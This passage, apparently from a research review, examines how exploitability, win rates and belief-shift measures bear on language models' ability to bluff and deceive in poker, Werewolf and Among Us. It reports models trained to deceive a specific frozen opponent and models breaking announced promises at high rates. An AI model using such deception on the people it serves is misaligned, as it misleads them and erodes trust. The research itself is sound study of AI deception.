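A best response computed in advance may also stop working once the model detects it, and it can be highly exploitable itself. In *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026), the most exploitable strategy in one comparison was the full best response to the opponent with the mildest faults. The paper instead studies responses computed on the assumption that the opponent follows the estimated policy only some of the time. Against one opponent who called far too often, such a response kept 46% of the best response's gain with only 6% of its exploitability.

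The same risk applies to a language model that tries to exploit its opponent. Kingston and colleagues built a simple adaptive program that recorded its opponent's public actions and regularly recalculated its best response. In Kuhn poker, against an opponent that always bet, the program's winnings rose from 0.14 chips per hand in the first 100 hands to 0.34 afterwards. But in Leduc, against the equilibrium strategy, its losses grew from 0.09 to 0.26. The program did not account for how the equilibrium strategy's bets depend on its cards, so it learned to attack weaknesses that did not exist.

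It is unclear whether the language models themselves adapted. Kingston and colleagues compared each model's first 1,000 hands with its next 1,000 and found no reliable sign of adaptation. However, their adaptive program also showed almost no change by this measure, because it had done most of its learning within the first 1,000 hands.

Sobotka and colleagues found that, in shorter matches, language models responded less and less to new evidence. They measured the correlation between the changes in each model's estimates of its opponent and the changes that Bayes' rule requires. In repeated games with two actions, the correlation for the estimates read by the probes fell to less than half its initial value by the tenth round. For estimates that the models stated themselves, the correlation fell more slowly in GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 than in GPT-5.4 mini. An opponent might exploit this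 by playing one way at first and changing later. A test that starts every hand afresh could not detect this weakness.

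## What changes with more than two players, or with talk?

Zero exploitability guarantees at least the game value against one opponent but not against two, as a small extension of Kuhn poker shows.

### Three players and one bluff

A three-player version of the game adds a second queen to the deck. Player 1 holds a jack or a king with equal probability, and players 2 and 3 each hold a queen. Everyone antes one chip. Player 1 either checks, which leads to a showdown, or bets one chip. If player 1 bets, players 2 and 3 each call or fold without seeing the other's choice. They split the pot if both show down queens against a jack.

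In one equilibrium, player 1 bets every king and a third of their jacks, and players 2 and 3 each call half the time. A bluff wins the three antes if both opponents fold, which happens a quarter of the time, and otherwise loses a chip, so it breaks even (1/4 × 3 − 3/4 × 1 = 0). Calling also breaks even, because one bet in four is a bluff, and calling a bluff gains 4 chips if the other queen folds or 2 if both call, for an average of 3. Player 1 wins one chip per hand on average, the others lose half a chip each, and no player can do better by changing only their own policy.

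Two players who change together can do better, even without seeing each other's cards.

| Who changes policy | What they do | Their joint gain, chips per hand |
|---|---|---|
| Any one player | anything | at most 0 |
| Players 2 and 3 | one always calls, the other always folds | 1/6 |
| Players 1 and 2 | player 1 always bets, player 2 always calls | 1/4 |

When players 2 and 3 cooperate, player 1 still gets one call for each bet with a king but never succeeds with a bluff. When players 1 and 2 cooperate, player 2 calls and takes half of every pot that player 3 would have won by catching a bluff.

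A single opponent can also hurt another player without gaining anything. If player 2 starts folding every time, player 2's average stays at −1/2, but player 1 loses 1/12 of a chip per hand to player 3. This cannot happen in a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's loss is the other's gain.

Strategies from different equilibria also need not form an equilibrium when combined. In a second equilibrium of this game, player 2 calls three-quarters of bets, player 3 never calls, and player 1 bluffs with a quarter of their jacks. A third equilibrium swaps the roles of players 2 and 3. In both, players 2 and 3 each lose 0.44 chips per hand. If each has learned the equilibrium in which they are the caller, both call three-quarters of bets and each loses 0.58 chips per hand, even though each is playing an exact equilibrium policy. If each has instead learned the equilibrium in which the other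 calls, nobody calls, and player 1 can win every pot by betting every hand.

In *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, Brown and Sandholm (2019) use the Lemonade Stand Game to illustrate the problem. Each player chooses a point on a ring and wants to be far from the others. Equal spacing is an equilibrium, but there are infinitely many ways to space the players equally. If each player independently chooses one of these equilibria, the players will probably not end up equally spaced.

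### What each measure bounds

Let π be the policies of all the players and π₋ᵢ the policies of everyone except player i. The most that player i can gain by changing policy alone is

Gᵢ(π) = max over π′ᵢ of uᵢ(π′ᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(π)

An evaluator can use this formula to test one agent. Copies of the agent fill every seat but one, and an attacker in the last seat looks for a best response, as in the three-player tests of Solly. The result bounds what a lone attacker can win from those copies.

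*Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2026) defines exploitability as the largest Gᵢ of any player. Ganzfried notes that the term traditionally applies only to two-player zero-sum games. The sum of the players' gains is NashConv, which he calls the "sum gap". Both are zero exactly when the policies form an equilibrium, so they measure how close the players are to one. They do not limit how much any player can lose, and both are zero in the first equilibrium above.

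Calculating these gains can be much easier than finding an equilibrium. Ganzfried knows of no algorithm that finds an exact equilibrium for three-player Kuhn poker with a five-card deck, although each player has only 20 information sets. Calculating the gains for a given set of policies requires only one best response per player. His own method repeatedly adjusted the policies to reduce the sum of the gains and reached an exploitability of 0.0016. Reducing the largest gain directly gave a worse result, 0.0236, because the largest gain changes less smoothly than the sum.

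Coalitions need a separate measure. Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2026), in *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation*, define coalition exploitability as the largest average gain per member that any permitted group S can achieve by changing together:

C(π) = max over S and π′_S of (1/|S|) · sum over i in S of [uᵢ(π′_S, π₋S) − uᵢ(π)]

In the example, C is 1/8, which comes from the coalition of players 1 and 2. Averaging assumes that coalition members share their winnings. This matters when players 2 and 3 cooperate, because the one who calls collects the entire gain. Many games have no strategy that is safe against every coalition, so Liu and colleagues look for the joint strategy that minimizes C.

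If the coalition contains everyone except the agent, its joint best response gives the agent's lowest possible average result. For player 1 in the first equilibrium, that is 5/6 of a chip. Only this figure provides the kind of guarantee that exploitability provides with two players. It is also harder to calculate, because the attackers hold different private cards and each must act without knowing the others'.

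### Pluribus

Brown and Sandholm faced these problems when they built Pluribus, a program for six-player no-limit hold'em. Nobody had an efficient method for finding an equilibrium in such a game, and they doubted that playing one would be wise. They aimed instead to beat strong humans consistently, and tested the program in matches.

In the first test, one copy of Pluribus played 10,000 hands over 12 days against five professionals at a time, from a pool of 13. It won 48 mbb/h after AIVAT correction, with a standard error of 25. In the second, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus and lost an average of 32 mbb/h, with a standard error of 15. Brown and Sandholm report one-tailed p-values of 0.028 for the first test and 0.014 for the second. A two-sided 95% interval for the first result runs from about −1 to +97 mbb/h, so the evidence that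 Pluribus was ahead is reasonable but not overwhelming.

The second test resembles the lone-attacker measure, since copies of Pluribus filled all the other seats and did not adapt to their opponents. But each human played only 5,000 hands and so had little chance to find a weakness. Neither test examined coalitions. The copies did not know whom they were playing, so they could not deliberately work together against the human. The professionals in the first test played under aliases, did not know who else was taking part and received bonuses for their individual results.

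### Why conversation makes a best response hard to calculate

*Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of Werewolf in which two players are secretly werewolves and the other four are villagers. The werewolves know each other and kill someone every night. Each day, every surviving player makes a speech and the group votes to execute one player. The villagers win if they eliminate both werewolves, and the werewolves win once they equal or outnumber the villagers.

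A best responder in this game has to search over speeches as well as votes. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10⁹⁴ strings of 20 words. Most are nonsense, but there are still too many sensible ones to list.

The evaluated agent's replies cause a similar problem. To use Bayes' rule to update the probability that the agent is a werewolf after a speech, the best responder needs the probability that the agent would make exactly that speech in each role. The evaluator can sample replies, as in poker, but the same long conversation will almost never occur twice.

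Brown and Sandholm treat Dota 2, a video game played by two teams of five, as a two-player game because teammates share a goal and can communicate freely. Villagers also share a goal, but they don't know who their teammates are, and the werewolves hear everything they say. Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate privately before moving simultaneously, has no fixed teams. Any group might cooperate for a few turns, so an evaluator has to decide which coalitions to allow.

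Ignoring the messages in Diplomacy would simplify evaluation but leave out much of the deception. *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes Cicero, a Diplomacy program from 2022, as using reinforcement learning to choose moves and a separate dialogue component to write messages that matched its intentions. An attacker that could only move pieces could not test whether a false promise would mislead such a program.

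Bluff, also called Cheat, has no free conversation, but every turn involves a claim that may be false. Players discard cards face down while stating what they are, others may challenge, and the first player to run out of cards wins. BluffJAX, the game library by Reddi and colleagues, includes Bluff for three or more players and Werewolf for six. It reports exploitability only for Kuhn poker and Leduc. For larger poker games it reports chips per hand, and for Bluff and Werewolf it reports win rates.

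Large game trees are enough to rule out the exact calculation, even without conversation. BluffJAX uses win rates for its version of Werewolf, which allows just seven actions, and for the two-player bidding game Goofspiel. The win rates come from matches against a fixed program trained by self-play, so they have the limitations of any score against a fixed opponent. In Bluff, neither of the tested learners broke even, partly because many games reached the time limit and counted as draws.

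Researchers who build Werewolf agents that speak freely also rely on fixed opponents. *Learning Strategic Language Agents in the Werewolf Game* (2025) groups possible speeches into a limited set of strategies for a version of CFR to choose among. It then compares the agent with four others over 100 games per side. *CaM-Wolf* (2026) tests each component's contribution over 50 games per setting. With 50 games, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is 7 percentage points, so even a 15-point difference between two settings could be luck.

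### Attackers trained in games with talk

Sarkar and colleagues trained language models to play a version of the video game Among Us. Four crewmates complete tasks while one imposter tries to kill them. When a player finds a body, the players discuss it in free text and vote on whom to eject. The researchers repeatedly trained imposters against the current crewmates, then crewmates against those imposters. An imposter earned a reward for winning and another when its message made the crewmates less likely to suspect it.

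After a few rounds, the crewmates won between 51% and 56% of games against imposters trained to beat them, depending on the training run. The imposters had learned to accuse others and to imitate crewmates' speech. Sarkar and colleagues also plotted how well newly trained crewmates did against each set of imposters, and interpret the narrowing gap between the two curves as a sign of robustness. Exact best responses gave reliable limits on the game value for Cepheus, but here either learner may have missed a better strategy, so the true gap could be wider.

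In an earlier training setup, the crewmates won nearly every game by staying silent and voting out whoever spoke, since only the imposter did. An imposter who knew this convention could beat it by saying nothing. The researchers prevented such conventions by keeping one crewmate's policy fixed during training.

He et al. provide the clearest case of an attack on a frozen language model. They first trained Qwen3-4B to imitate the winning players in recorded games, then used reinforcement learning against the frozen model, Gemma-3-27B, which is much larger. Qwen controlled one seat during training and its whole team during tests. In Werewolf and two other hidden-role games, its win rate against Gemma rose from 33% before training to 57% after imitation and 81% after reinforcement learning.

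Even Qwen3-1.7B, with about a sixteenth of Gemma's parameters, won 81% of these games after training against Gemma. GPT-5-mini, which had no such training, won 64%, although it had a higher rating than the trained 1.7B model across 17 social games.

Some of the improvement was general skill. A version of Qwen3-4B that trained only against itself reached 69% against Gemma. We can separate general skill from exploitation of one opponent by comparing the results against Gemma with those against Qwen3.8-27B, which was not used in training. The table shows Qwen3-4B's win rates over six games, three of which it had not trained on.

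| Side played by Qwen3-4B | Opponent | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, such as villagers | Gemma-3-27B | 44.4% | 61.1% |
| Majority, such as villagers | Qwen3.8-27B | 40.8% | 57.2% |
| Hidden, such as werewolves | Gemma-3-27B | 51.9% | 74.4% |
| Hidden, such as werewolves | Qwen3.8-27B | 37.5% | 37.5% |

The majority side's improvement carried over almost completely to the new opponent, but the hidden side's did not carry over at all. This suggests the model had learned to deceive Gemma in particular, much as a Kuhn player might learn to bluff with every jack against someone who always folds queens. Its methods also changed, with hidden players more often accusing people they knew to be innocent but telling fewer falsehoods that the game record could disprove.

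He and colleagues repeated the main training run and again reached 81% on the three training games, so that result does not depend on one lucky run. The length of training matters more for the hidden side. Over all six games, its win rate against Gemma fell from 74% after 180 updates to 64% after 240, mostly because of losses in the games it had not trained on.

Self-play can also produce stronger deceivers. *One Model, All Roles* (2026) trained one model to play both werewolves and villagers, and the werewolves' win rate rose from about 55% to 72%. Because the villagers were learning too, the training was not a search for the best response to a fixed villager policy.

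### What an evaluator can still claim

An evaluator can find a lower bound on exploitability even when there are many possible messages and replies are hard to predict. An attacker limited to a hundred stock sentences provides one, just as LBR does with a short list of bets. The attacker doesn't need a list of the agent's possible replies, because it can learn from the ones it receives.

Turning a win rate into exploitability requires a reference point, and nobody knows the game value of Werewolf. It helps to play both sides equally often, as He and colleagues did. If each team could be treated as a single player, a flawless team would then win at least half its games on average, so the 81% result would mean Gemma's average exploitability is at least about 31 percentage points. That estimate is only a rough guide because villagers cannot coordinate in private, but the 81% win rate doesn't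 depend on treating teams as single players.

Researchers who make a claim about a game with several players or free conversation have to state which attackers it covers. They should specify which seats the attackers control, whether they can coordinate, what they may say, who fills the other seats and how much training the attackers had. For example, Qwen3-4B was trained for 180 updates in a single seat. When it controlled a whole team, it won 81% of 360 matches against Gemma-3-27B across three games.

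## What do these measures say about the ability to deceive?

Suppose the first player in Kuhn poker bets with a jack and the second player folds a queen. The bettor may be bluffing with the right share of their jacks, which exploitability tests. They may have noticed that this opponent folds too often, an ability that is reflected in winnings. They may also have made the opponent believe something false, perhaps intentionally.

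A player can have some of these abilities without the others. Someone who rolls a die to follow equilibrium probabilities written on a card bluffs at the right frequencies without thinking about the opponent. A con artist who knows only one trick may fool nearly everyone who hasn't seen it but will fail against anyone who has.

### Does an equilibrium bluff deceive anyone?

Suppose the first player bets every king and a third of their jacks. After a bet, a second player who holds a queen and knows this policy correctly believes there is a 1/4 probability that the first player has a jack. Philosophers and economists disagree about whether the bluff deceives such a player.

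*Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling* (Fallis and Lewis, 2017) describes the traditional analysis of deception, on which a deceiver intentionally causes a victim to have a false belief. The second player has no false belief, because that player knows the correct odds and was just unlucky with the card. The same puzzle arises with animals that imitate other species. A receiver that knows about mimics learns from the signal that it faces either the real thing or a mimic, which is true. *Animal deception and the content of signals*, also by Fallis and Lewis, still treats mimicry as a prototypical case of deception and proposes a new account of what signals mean in order to include it. *Skyrms on the Possibility of Universal Deception* (2015) takes a stricter view of a related kind of signal, arguing that it leaves the receiver less well informed than she could have been but does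 not mislead her.

This disagreement matters for exploitability because a best responder has access to every probability in the agent's policy, so its odds are always correct. If deception requires mistaken odds, the best responder is never deceived, and exploitability cannot measure deception.

Other definitions do allow deception in equilibrium. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, use one that refers only to behaviour, which they take from *Honesty Is the Best Policy*, a paper by Ward and others. A player S deceives a player T about a proposition if three conditions hold:

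- S intentionally causes T's decision.
- T believes the proposition, and it is false.
- S does not believe it.

Here, an agent believes a proposition when it acts as though it had observed the proposition to be true and would have acted differently had it observed the proposition to be false. S intends an outcome when S would be willing to switch to another policy if that outcome were guaranteed anyway.

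Sahbane and colleagues use a small war game as an example. A defender, who is strong nine times in ten, either stands firm or retreats. An attacker sees that choice but not the defender's strength, and gains from attacking only if the defender is weak. In equilibrium, the defender always stands firm, and the attacker attacks only if the defender retreats. Sahbane and colleagues conclude that a weak defender who stands firm deceives the attacker, because the attacker acts as if it had seen a strong one. They count this as deception even if the attacker knows that one defender in ten is weak.

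Suppose that in Kuhn poker the first player bets with a jack and the second player folds a queen. The second player acts as they would if they had seen a king, and would have called if they had seen the jack. Under the definition, they therefore falsely "believe" that the bettor has a king, and the bettor does not believe this. Whether the bettor intends to cause the belief is less clear, because in equilibrium bluffing and checking with a jack both lose one chip on average. But the bluff would lose two chips if the second player did not fold, and a bettor who was sure of winning the pot anyway would have no reason to bet, so the intention condition is probably met.

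If the second player calls with the queen, they have acted as if they had seen the jack, so there is no false belief. The second player holds the queen against half of all bluffs, and an equilibrium player folds it to two-thirds of those, so by this definition one in three equilibrium bluffs deceives the second player.

Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, defines deception by comparing beliefs instead of actions. A message or action is deceptive if another available one would have left the receiver with beliefs closer to the truth. It is also a bluff if the sender would have done better with a different action had the receiver known the truth. When the second player has a queen, a check from this first player would reveal a jack, while a bet lowers the probability of a jack to 1/4. If the cards were face up, betting the jack would lose two chips and checking would lose one. Betting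 the jack is therefore a bluff in Sobel's sense, whether or not the second player calls.

But if the second player has a king, the bet reveals the jack, because this first player never bets a queen. Half of the equilibrium bluffs therefore deceive by Sobel's definition. Sobel notes that the economists Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani count beliefs as false only if they conflict with the players' prior information and strategies. That rules out deception in equilibrium, so none of these bluffs would count as deceptive.

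None of these definitions requires the bettor to have anything like a conscious plan, but Sahbane and colleagues do require that the agent would adapt its policy if its actions had different effects. The person with the card and the die would fail that test, and so would a program that only looks up stored probabilities. Any intention behind such a program's bluffs would belong to the process that computed the probabilities.

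### A perfect player who never opens with a bluff

Exploitability doesn't show whether an agent bluffs in a given position. *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* shows that the first player in Kuhn poker has a family of equilibrium strategies. If they bet a king with probability γ, they must bet a jack with probability γ/3 and, after checking a queen, call a bet with probability 1/3 + γ/3. The strategy used so far has γ = 1. With γ = 0, the first player checks every hand, so they never bluff. If the second player then bets, the first player folds a jack, calls with a third of their queens and always calls with a king.

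To confirm that nobody can exploit this player, we calculate what the second player can win with each card after the check.

| Second player's card | Average if they check | Average if they bet | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Queen | 0 | −1/2 | 0 |
| King | 1 | 7/6 | 7/6 |

With a jack, for example, the second player's bet breaks even against a player holding a queen, who folds two-thirds of the time, and loses two chips against a king, for an average of −1. The second player's best results with a jack, queen and king average (−1 + 0 + 7/6)/3 = 1/18, exactly what the second player can win against any flawless opponent. The exploitability is therefore zero, as it is for the player who bluffs with a third of their jacks.

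This player still conceals information, because a check could come from any card. Kuhn calls checking a king "underbidding", and poker players call it slow-playing. If the second player would take an unexpected bet as a sign of a king, then checking the king is deceptive by Sobel's definition, though it isn't a bluff. With the cards face up, the king would win one chip whether the player checked or bet.

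### What is the ability to bluff worth?

The second player has only one equilibrium strategy, and it includes bluffing with a third of their jacks after a check. If they never bluffed, a bet after a check would always mean a king, so the first player could safely fold every queen.

The next table compares equilibrium play with the best the two players can do when the second player never bluffs. In both cases, the first player bets every king and a third of their jacks, and the second player calls with a third of their queens. The first player calls with two-thirds of their queens when the second player may bluff, and with none otherwise.

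| First player's card | Second player's card | First player's result, with bluffs | First player's result, without bluffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | Queen | −2/3 | −2/3 |
| Jack | King | −4/3 | −4/3 |
| Queen | Jack | 1 | 1 |
| Queen | King | −5/3 | −1 |
| King | Jack | 1 | 1 |
| King | Queen | 4/3 | 4/3 |
| **Average over six deals** | | **−1/18** | **+1/18** |

The second player cannot improve on the last column without bluffing. The first player's jacks and kings together win the same amount however often the second player calls with a queen, so calling more or less often does not help. The first player cannot win more either, because bluffing and checking with a jack both lose one chip on average. Kuhn's payoff matrix gives the same answer when we delete the two columns in which the second player bluffs.

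The second player's guaranteed result therefore falls from +1/18 to −1/18, so the ability to bluff is worth 1/9 of a chip per hand. The whole difference comes from the deal in which a queen faces a king. The bluffs themselves gain nothing on average, because a second player holding a jack loses one chip per hand whether or not they bluff. Bluffing helps because it forces the first player to call with some queens, and those calls lose to kings.

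The ability to bluff is worth nothing to the first player in this game, because the strategy with no opening bluffs is as good as any other. The values also depend on bet size. Kuhn solved the game for other ratios of bet to ante, and repeating the calculation without bluffs gives the following values, in antes per hand.

| Size of the bet, in antes | Worth of bluffing to the first player | Worth of bluffing to the second player |
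|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/30 | 1/15 |
| 1 | 0 | 1/9 |
| 3/2 | 0 | 1/14 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |

When the bet is twice the ante, an equilibrium player never calls with a queen, so a player gains nothing by betting a king and has no profitable king bets to disguise by bluffing.

The same subtraction works outside poker. In the war game, the defender gets 2 points for avoiding an attack and 1 for taking the action that suits their strength. A weak defender gets 2 by standing firm and 1 by retreating. Since one defender in ten is weak, a ban on deception would lower the defender's average score by 0.1 points per game.

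These figures describe what deception is worth in a game, and they say nothing about any particular agent's skill. But they help an evaluator choose a test. In the second seat of Kuhn poker, a player who never bluffs has an exploitability of at least 1/9. If they bluff with a share c of their jacks, up to a third, the minimum becomes

1/9 − c/3

because each bluff makes a queen fold in one deal out of six, turning a loss of one chip into a gain of one. An agent with an exploitability of 0.02 in that seat must therefore bluff with at least 27% of its jacks. The same score in the first seat would not show that it ever opens with a bluff.

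In larger games, the evaluator would also have to decide which bets to ban. It is unclear, for instance, whether the ban should cover semi-bluffs.

### How far does a bluff shift the opponent's belief?

Measuring beliefs directly comes closer to the everyday meaning of deception. *Comment on “Deception as Cooperation”* describes the philosopher Brian Skyrms's criterion that a signal is deceptive if it benefits the sender and either lowers the probability the receiver assigns to the truth or raises the probability they assign to something false. The natural baseline is the receiver's belief before the signal, but Sobel uses the belief that another available message would have produced. After the equilibrium bluff against a queen, the receiver assigns a probability of 1/4 to a jack, which is a drop from 1/2 under the first baseline and from 1 under the second. A reported belief shift is therefore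 hard to interpret unless the evaluator states the baseline.

The next table uses the belief before the bet. The first player bets every king and a share b of their jacks. The second player holds a queen, knows b and updates correctly.

| Bluffing frequency b | Probability of a jack after a bet | Drop per bluff | Drop per jack dealt | Exploitability, chips per hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no bluffs | 0 | 0.056 |
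| 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/12 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/12 | 0.056 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0.222 |

A bluff shifts beliefs the most when bluffs are rare. If we multiply the shift by the frequency to account for this rarity, the result is the same for bluffing with a third of one's jacks as for bluffing with half, and it is highest between them, at about 41%. Belief shift and exploitability therefore rank bluffers differently, even against a perfectly informed opponent.

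A player who bets every jack causes no shift, because the bet is equally likely to come from a jack or a king. The same situation arises in *Maybe Lying Can't Exist*, which discusses whether predators that imitate their prey's mating signal are still being deceptive once mates and predators send it equally often and the signal favours neither possibility.

Human opponents rarely know b, so the evaluator has to ask them how likely they think a strong hand is, before and after the bet. Someone who wrongly assumes that the bettor never bluffs will give a jack a probability of 0 after an equilibrium bluff. A correct update would lower that probability only from 1/2 to 1/4, so the rest of the drop is the opponent's mistake. Only this mistake is a false belief in the traditional sense, so it is worth reporting separately. Asking may make people more suspicious.

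If the audience is a language model, errors in its beliefs may not be caused by the deceiver, since Kingston and colleagues found large errors in models' stated probabilities.

### Poker Arena's bluffing score

Singla, Garg and Singh (2026), in *Poker Arena*, score bluffing directly. They had seven language models play 50 no-limit hold'em tournaments against each other, a total of 1,000 hands, and rated each model on nine skills. The researchers count as a bluff any bet, raise or all-in after the first public cards appear, if the player's estimated chance of winning is below 35%. The bluffing score is

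0.40 · S + 0.25 · I + 0.20 · T + 0.15 · D

S is the share of bluffs after which every opponent folded. I is the share in which another language model, reading the player's written reasoning, judged that the player knew its hand was weak. T is the share of bluffs made when the public cards met one of several conditions that the researchers consider favourable. D is the share of the player's calls made with weak hands, divided by twice the share of its bets and raises that were bluffs, and is capped at 1.

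Grok 4 came first with 0.83, based on only six bluffs. Four made everyone fold, the judge rated all six as intentional, and five came with favourable public cards. D was 0.955, so the score is

0.40 · 0.667 + 0.25 · 1 + 0.20 · 0.833 + 0.15 · 0.955 ≈ 0.83

Six bluffs are too few for a ranking. Four folds out of six are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 30% to 90%, and one fold fewer would have lowered the score by 0.07. The researchers' rule assigns low confidence to any score based on fewer than 20 bluffs.

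The largest component, S, depends heavily on the opponent. In Kuhn poker, a bluff with a jack succeeds half the time against someone who always folds queens and a third of the time against an equilibrium player, however often the bluffer bluffs. S also doesn't account for how many chips a bluff risks. A bluff the size of the pot breaks even if opponents fold half the time, while one of ten times the pot breaks even only if they fold ten times in eleven. A model could raise S by going all-in whenever it bluffs, even if doing so lost it chips.

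The other components have problems too. The public cards count as favourable if they include an ace, king, queen, pair or three cards of one suit, or if they are all nines or lower. About 83% of the 22,100 possible sets of three opening public cards meet at least one of these conditions, so Grok's five out of six is what random timing would produce. D rewards players for calling with weak hands and for bluffing rarely. A model that never bluffs can get 0.15 from D alone.

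Component I is meant to separate planned bluffs from accidental ones, which exploitability and win rates cannot do. But a player can know its hand is weak without intending to make an opponent believe otherwise, and its written reasoning may not be what produced the action. The choice of judge is also a concern. Singla and colleagues say the judge comes from a model family with no contestant in the tournament, but they list it as GPT-5.4 mini, and GPT-5.4 also played.

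Claude Opus 4.6 won the most chips (15,730, compared with 3,705 for second-place Grok) but ranked fifth on the average of the nine scores. Singla and colleagues take this as evidence that a single leaderboard hides differences in skill. The result could equally mean that some of the nine scores measure skills that matter little for winning.

### Lying rates that account for opportunity

A raw count of lies can mislead because some situations offer more reason to lie than others. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures how often a model lies when a particular kind of lie is available. The researchers tested nine language models in six games with no hidden information. The prompt told the model which actions it and the other players had publicly announced. The model then chose its real action in private, and the researchers counted any departure from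 its announcement as a lie.

They sorted the lies by whom they would help if everyone else kept their word. In one game, volunteering pays $0, while not volunteering pays $1 if somebody else volunteers and loses $5 if nobody does. Suppose a model says it will volunteer and then doesn't. If another player has promised to volunteer, the lie earns the model $1 and costs the others nothing, so it is "win-win". If nobody else has promised to, everyone loses $5, and the lie is "sabotaging". The table shows how often, on average, the models told each kind of lie when they had the opportunity.

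| Kind of lie | Effect on the model | Effect on the group | Rate when available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | gains | no harm | 72.9% |
| Selfish | gains | harm | 38.4% |
| Altruistic | no gain | benefit | 27.7% |
| Sabotaging | no gain | no benefit | 19.3% |

The models broke 56.6% of their promises overall, with rates from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. For comparison, choosing at random would break half of the promises in the three games with two actions and five-sixths in the three games with six actions. The differences between kinds of lie are more informative, since they suggest that the models respond to payoffs and are less willing to profit at the group's expense. These differences are still only a rough guide because each kind of lie was available in a different mix of games.

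Shi and colleagues also had GPT-5.1 read the models' reasoning for 20,428 of these lies and rate how aware the model seemed of breaking a promise. For most models, the majority of lies showed little awareness. In many responses, the model only worked out which action had the highest payoff. The researchers acknowledge that a model's written reasoning may leave things out.

The experiment measures willingness to break a promise, so it is weak evidence about the ability to deceive. The researchers wrote the announcements, so the models never chose to make a false promise. Each model also played alone against announcements listed in the prompt, with no audience whose beliefs could change. Deception depends on the audience under Sobel's definition, because a lie does not deceive people who ignore it or correctly discount it.

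Bluffing research could likewise divide the number of bluffs by the number of opportunities to bluff. In Kuhn poker, that means counting bluffs per jack rather than per hand, separately for each seat.

### Is low exploitability evidence of an ability to deceive?

The best argument for exploitability is that it tests whether a bluffing strategy still works when the opponent knows it. Human opponents may fold because they are tired or new to the game, and a language-model judge may misread a player's reasoning, but a best responder has none of these weaknesses. In positions where bluffing has value, such as the second seat of Kuhn poker, an agent cannot score well without bluffing at close to the right rate. It must also make its bluffs look like its strong hands, which is part of deceiving a careful opponent.

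However, this is evidence of only a narrow capability. A table of probabilities can have zero exploitability without containing any model of what opponents believe, and it could not produce a lie in a conversation. Poker players also expect bluffs. *The Moral Poker Face* criticises an argument that everyday bluffing is morally acceptable, partly because the argument depends on people knowing that bluffing is part of the game. In everyday life they often don't know this, so a deceiver may not need the careful balance that poker requires.

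High exploitability does not show that an agent is bad at deceiving people. Sobel discusses a model by the economist Vincent Crawford in which one player announces a move before a game similar to matching pennies. Some announcers always tell the truth and some always lie, while some listeners believe whatever they hear. When sophisticated players are rare, those players don't randomize, and under a range of conditions the sophisticated announcer lies and deceives the believers. An announcer who always does the opposite of what they say never loses to believers, but is as exploitable as possible because anyone who knows the pattern wins every time.

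The difference is how much the victim has had time to learn. By the earlier estimate, a careful opponent needs about 144 hands to detect a player who bluffs with every jack. A deceiver who meets each person only once never faces an opponent with that much experience. To find out whether an agent could deceive people in such encounters, an evaluator has to test it on people who do not know its policy and measure what they come to believe.

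The table lists the measures discussed so far and what each can and cannot detect.

| Measure | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitability | errors in bluffing and calling that an informed opponent could punish | profit from weak opponents, false beliefs, intention, and bluffs in positions where equilibrium play can do without them |
| Winnings from a near-equilibrium opponent | actions that lose money even against flawless play | most errors in bluffing frequency |
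| Share of a best response's winnings | ability to profit from a given opponent's errors | how much the agent risks in doing so |
| Matches against people | success against opponents who can learn and adapt | weaknesses that people have no time to find, and why they folded |
| Value of being able to bluff | how much a game rewards bluffing | anything about a particular agent |
| Shift in the opponent's belief | how far a bluff or message moves someone away from the truth | whether the shift was profitable or intended |
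| Behavioural definition used by Sahbane and colleagues | decisions that the agent caused and that rest on a false belief | bluffs that fail, and systems that do not adapt |
| Bluffing score of Singla and colleagues | folds after bluffs, and stated awareness of a weak hand | cost of the bluffs, overall frequencies, and differences between tables |
| Lying rates of Shi and colleagues | willingness to break an assigned promise, by who benefits | whether anyone would have believed the promise |
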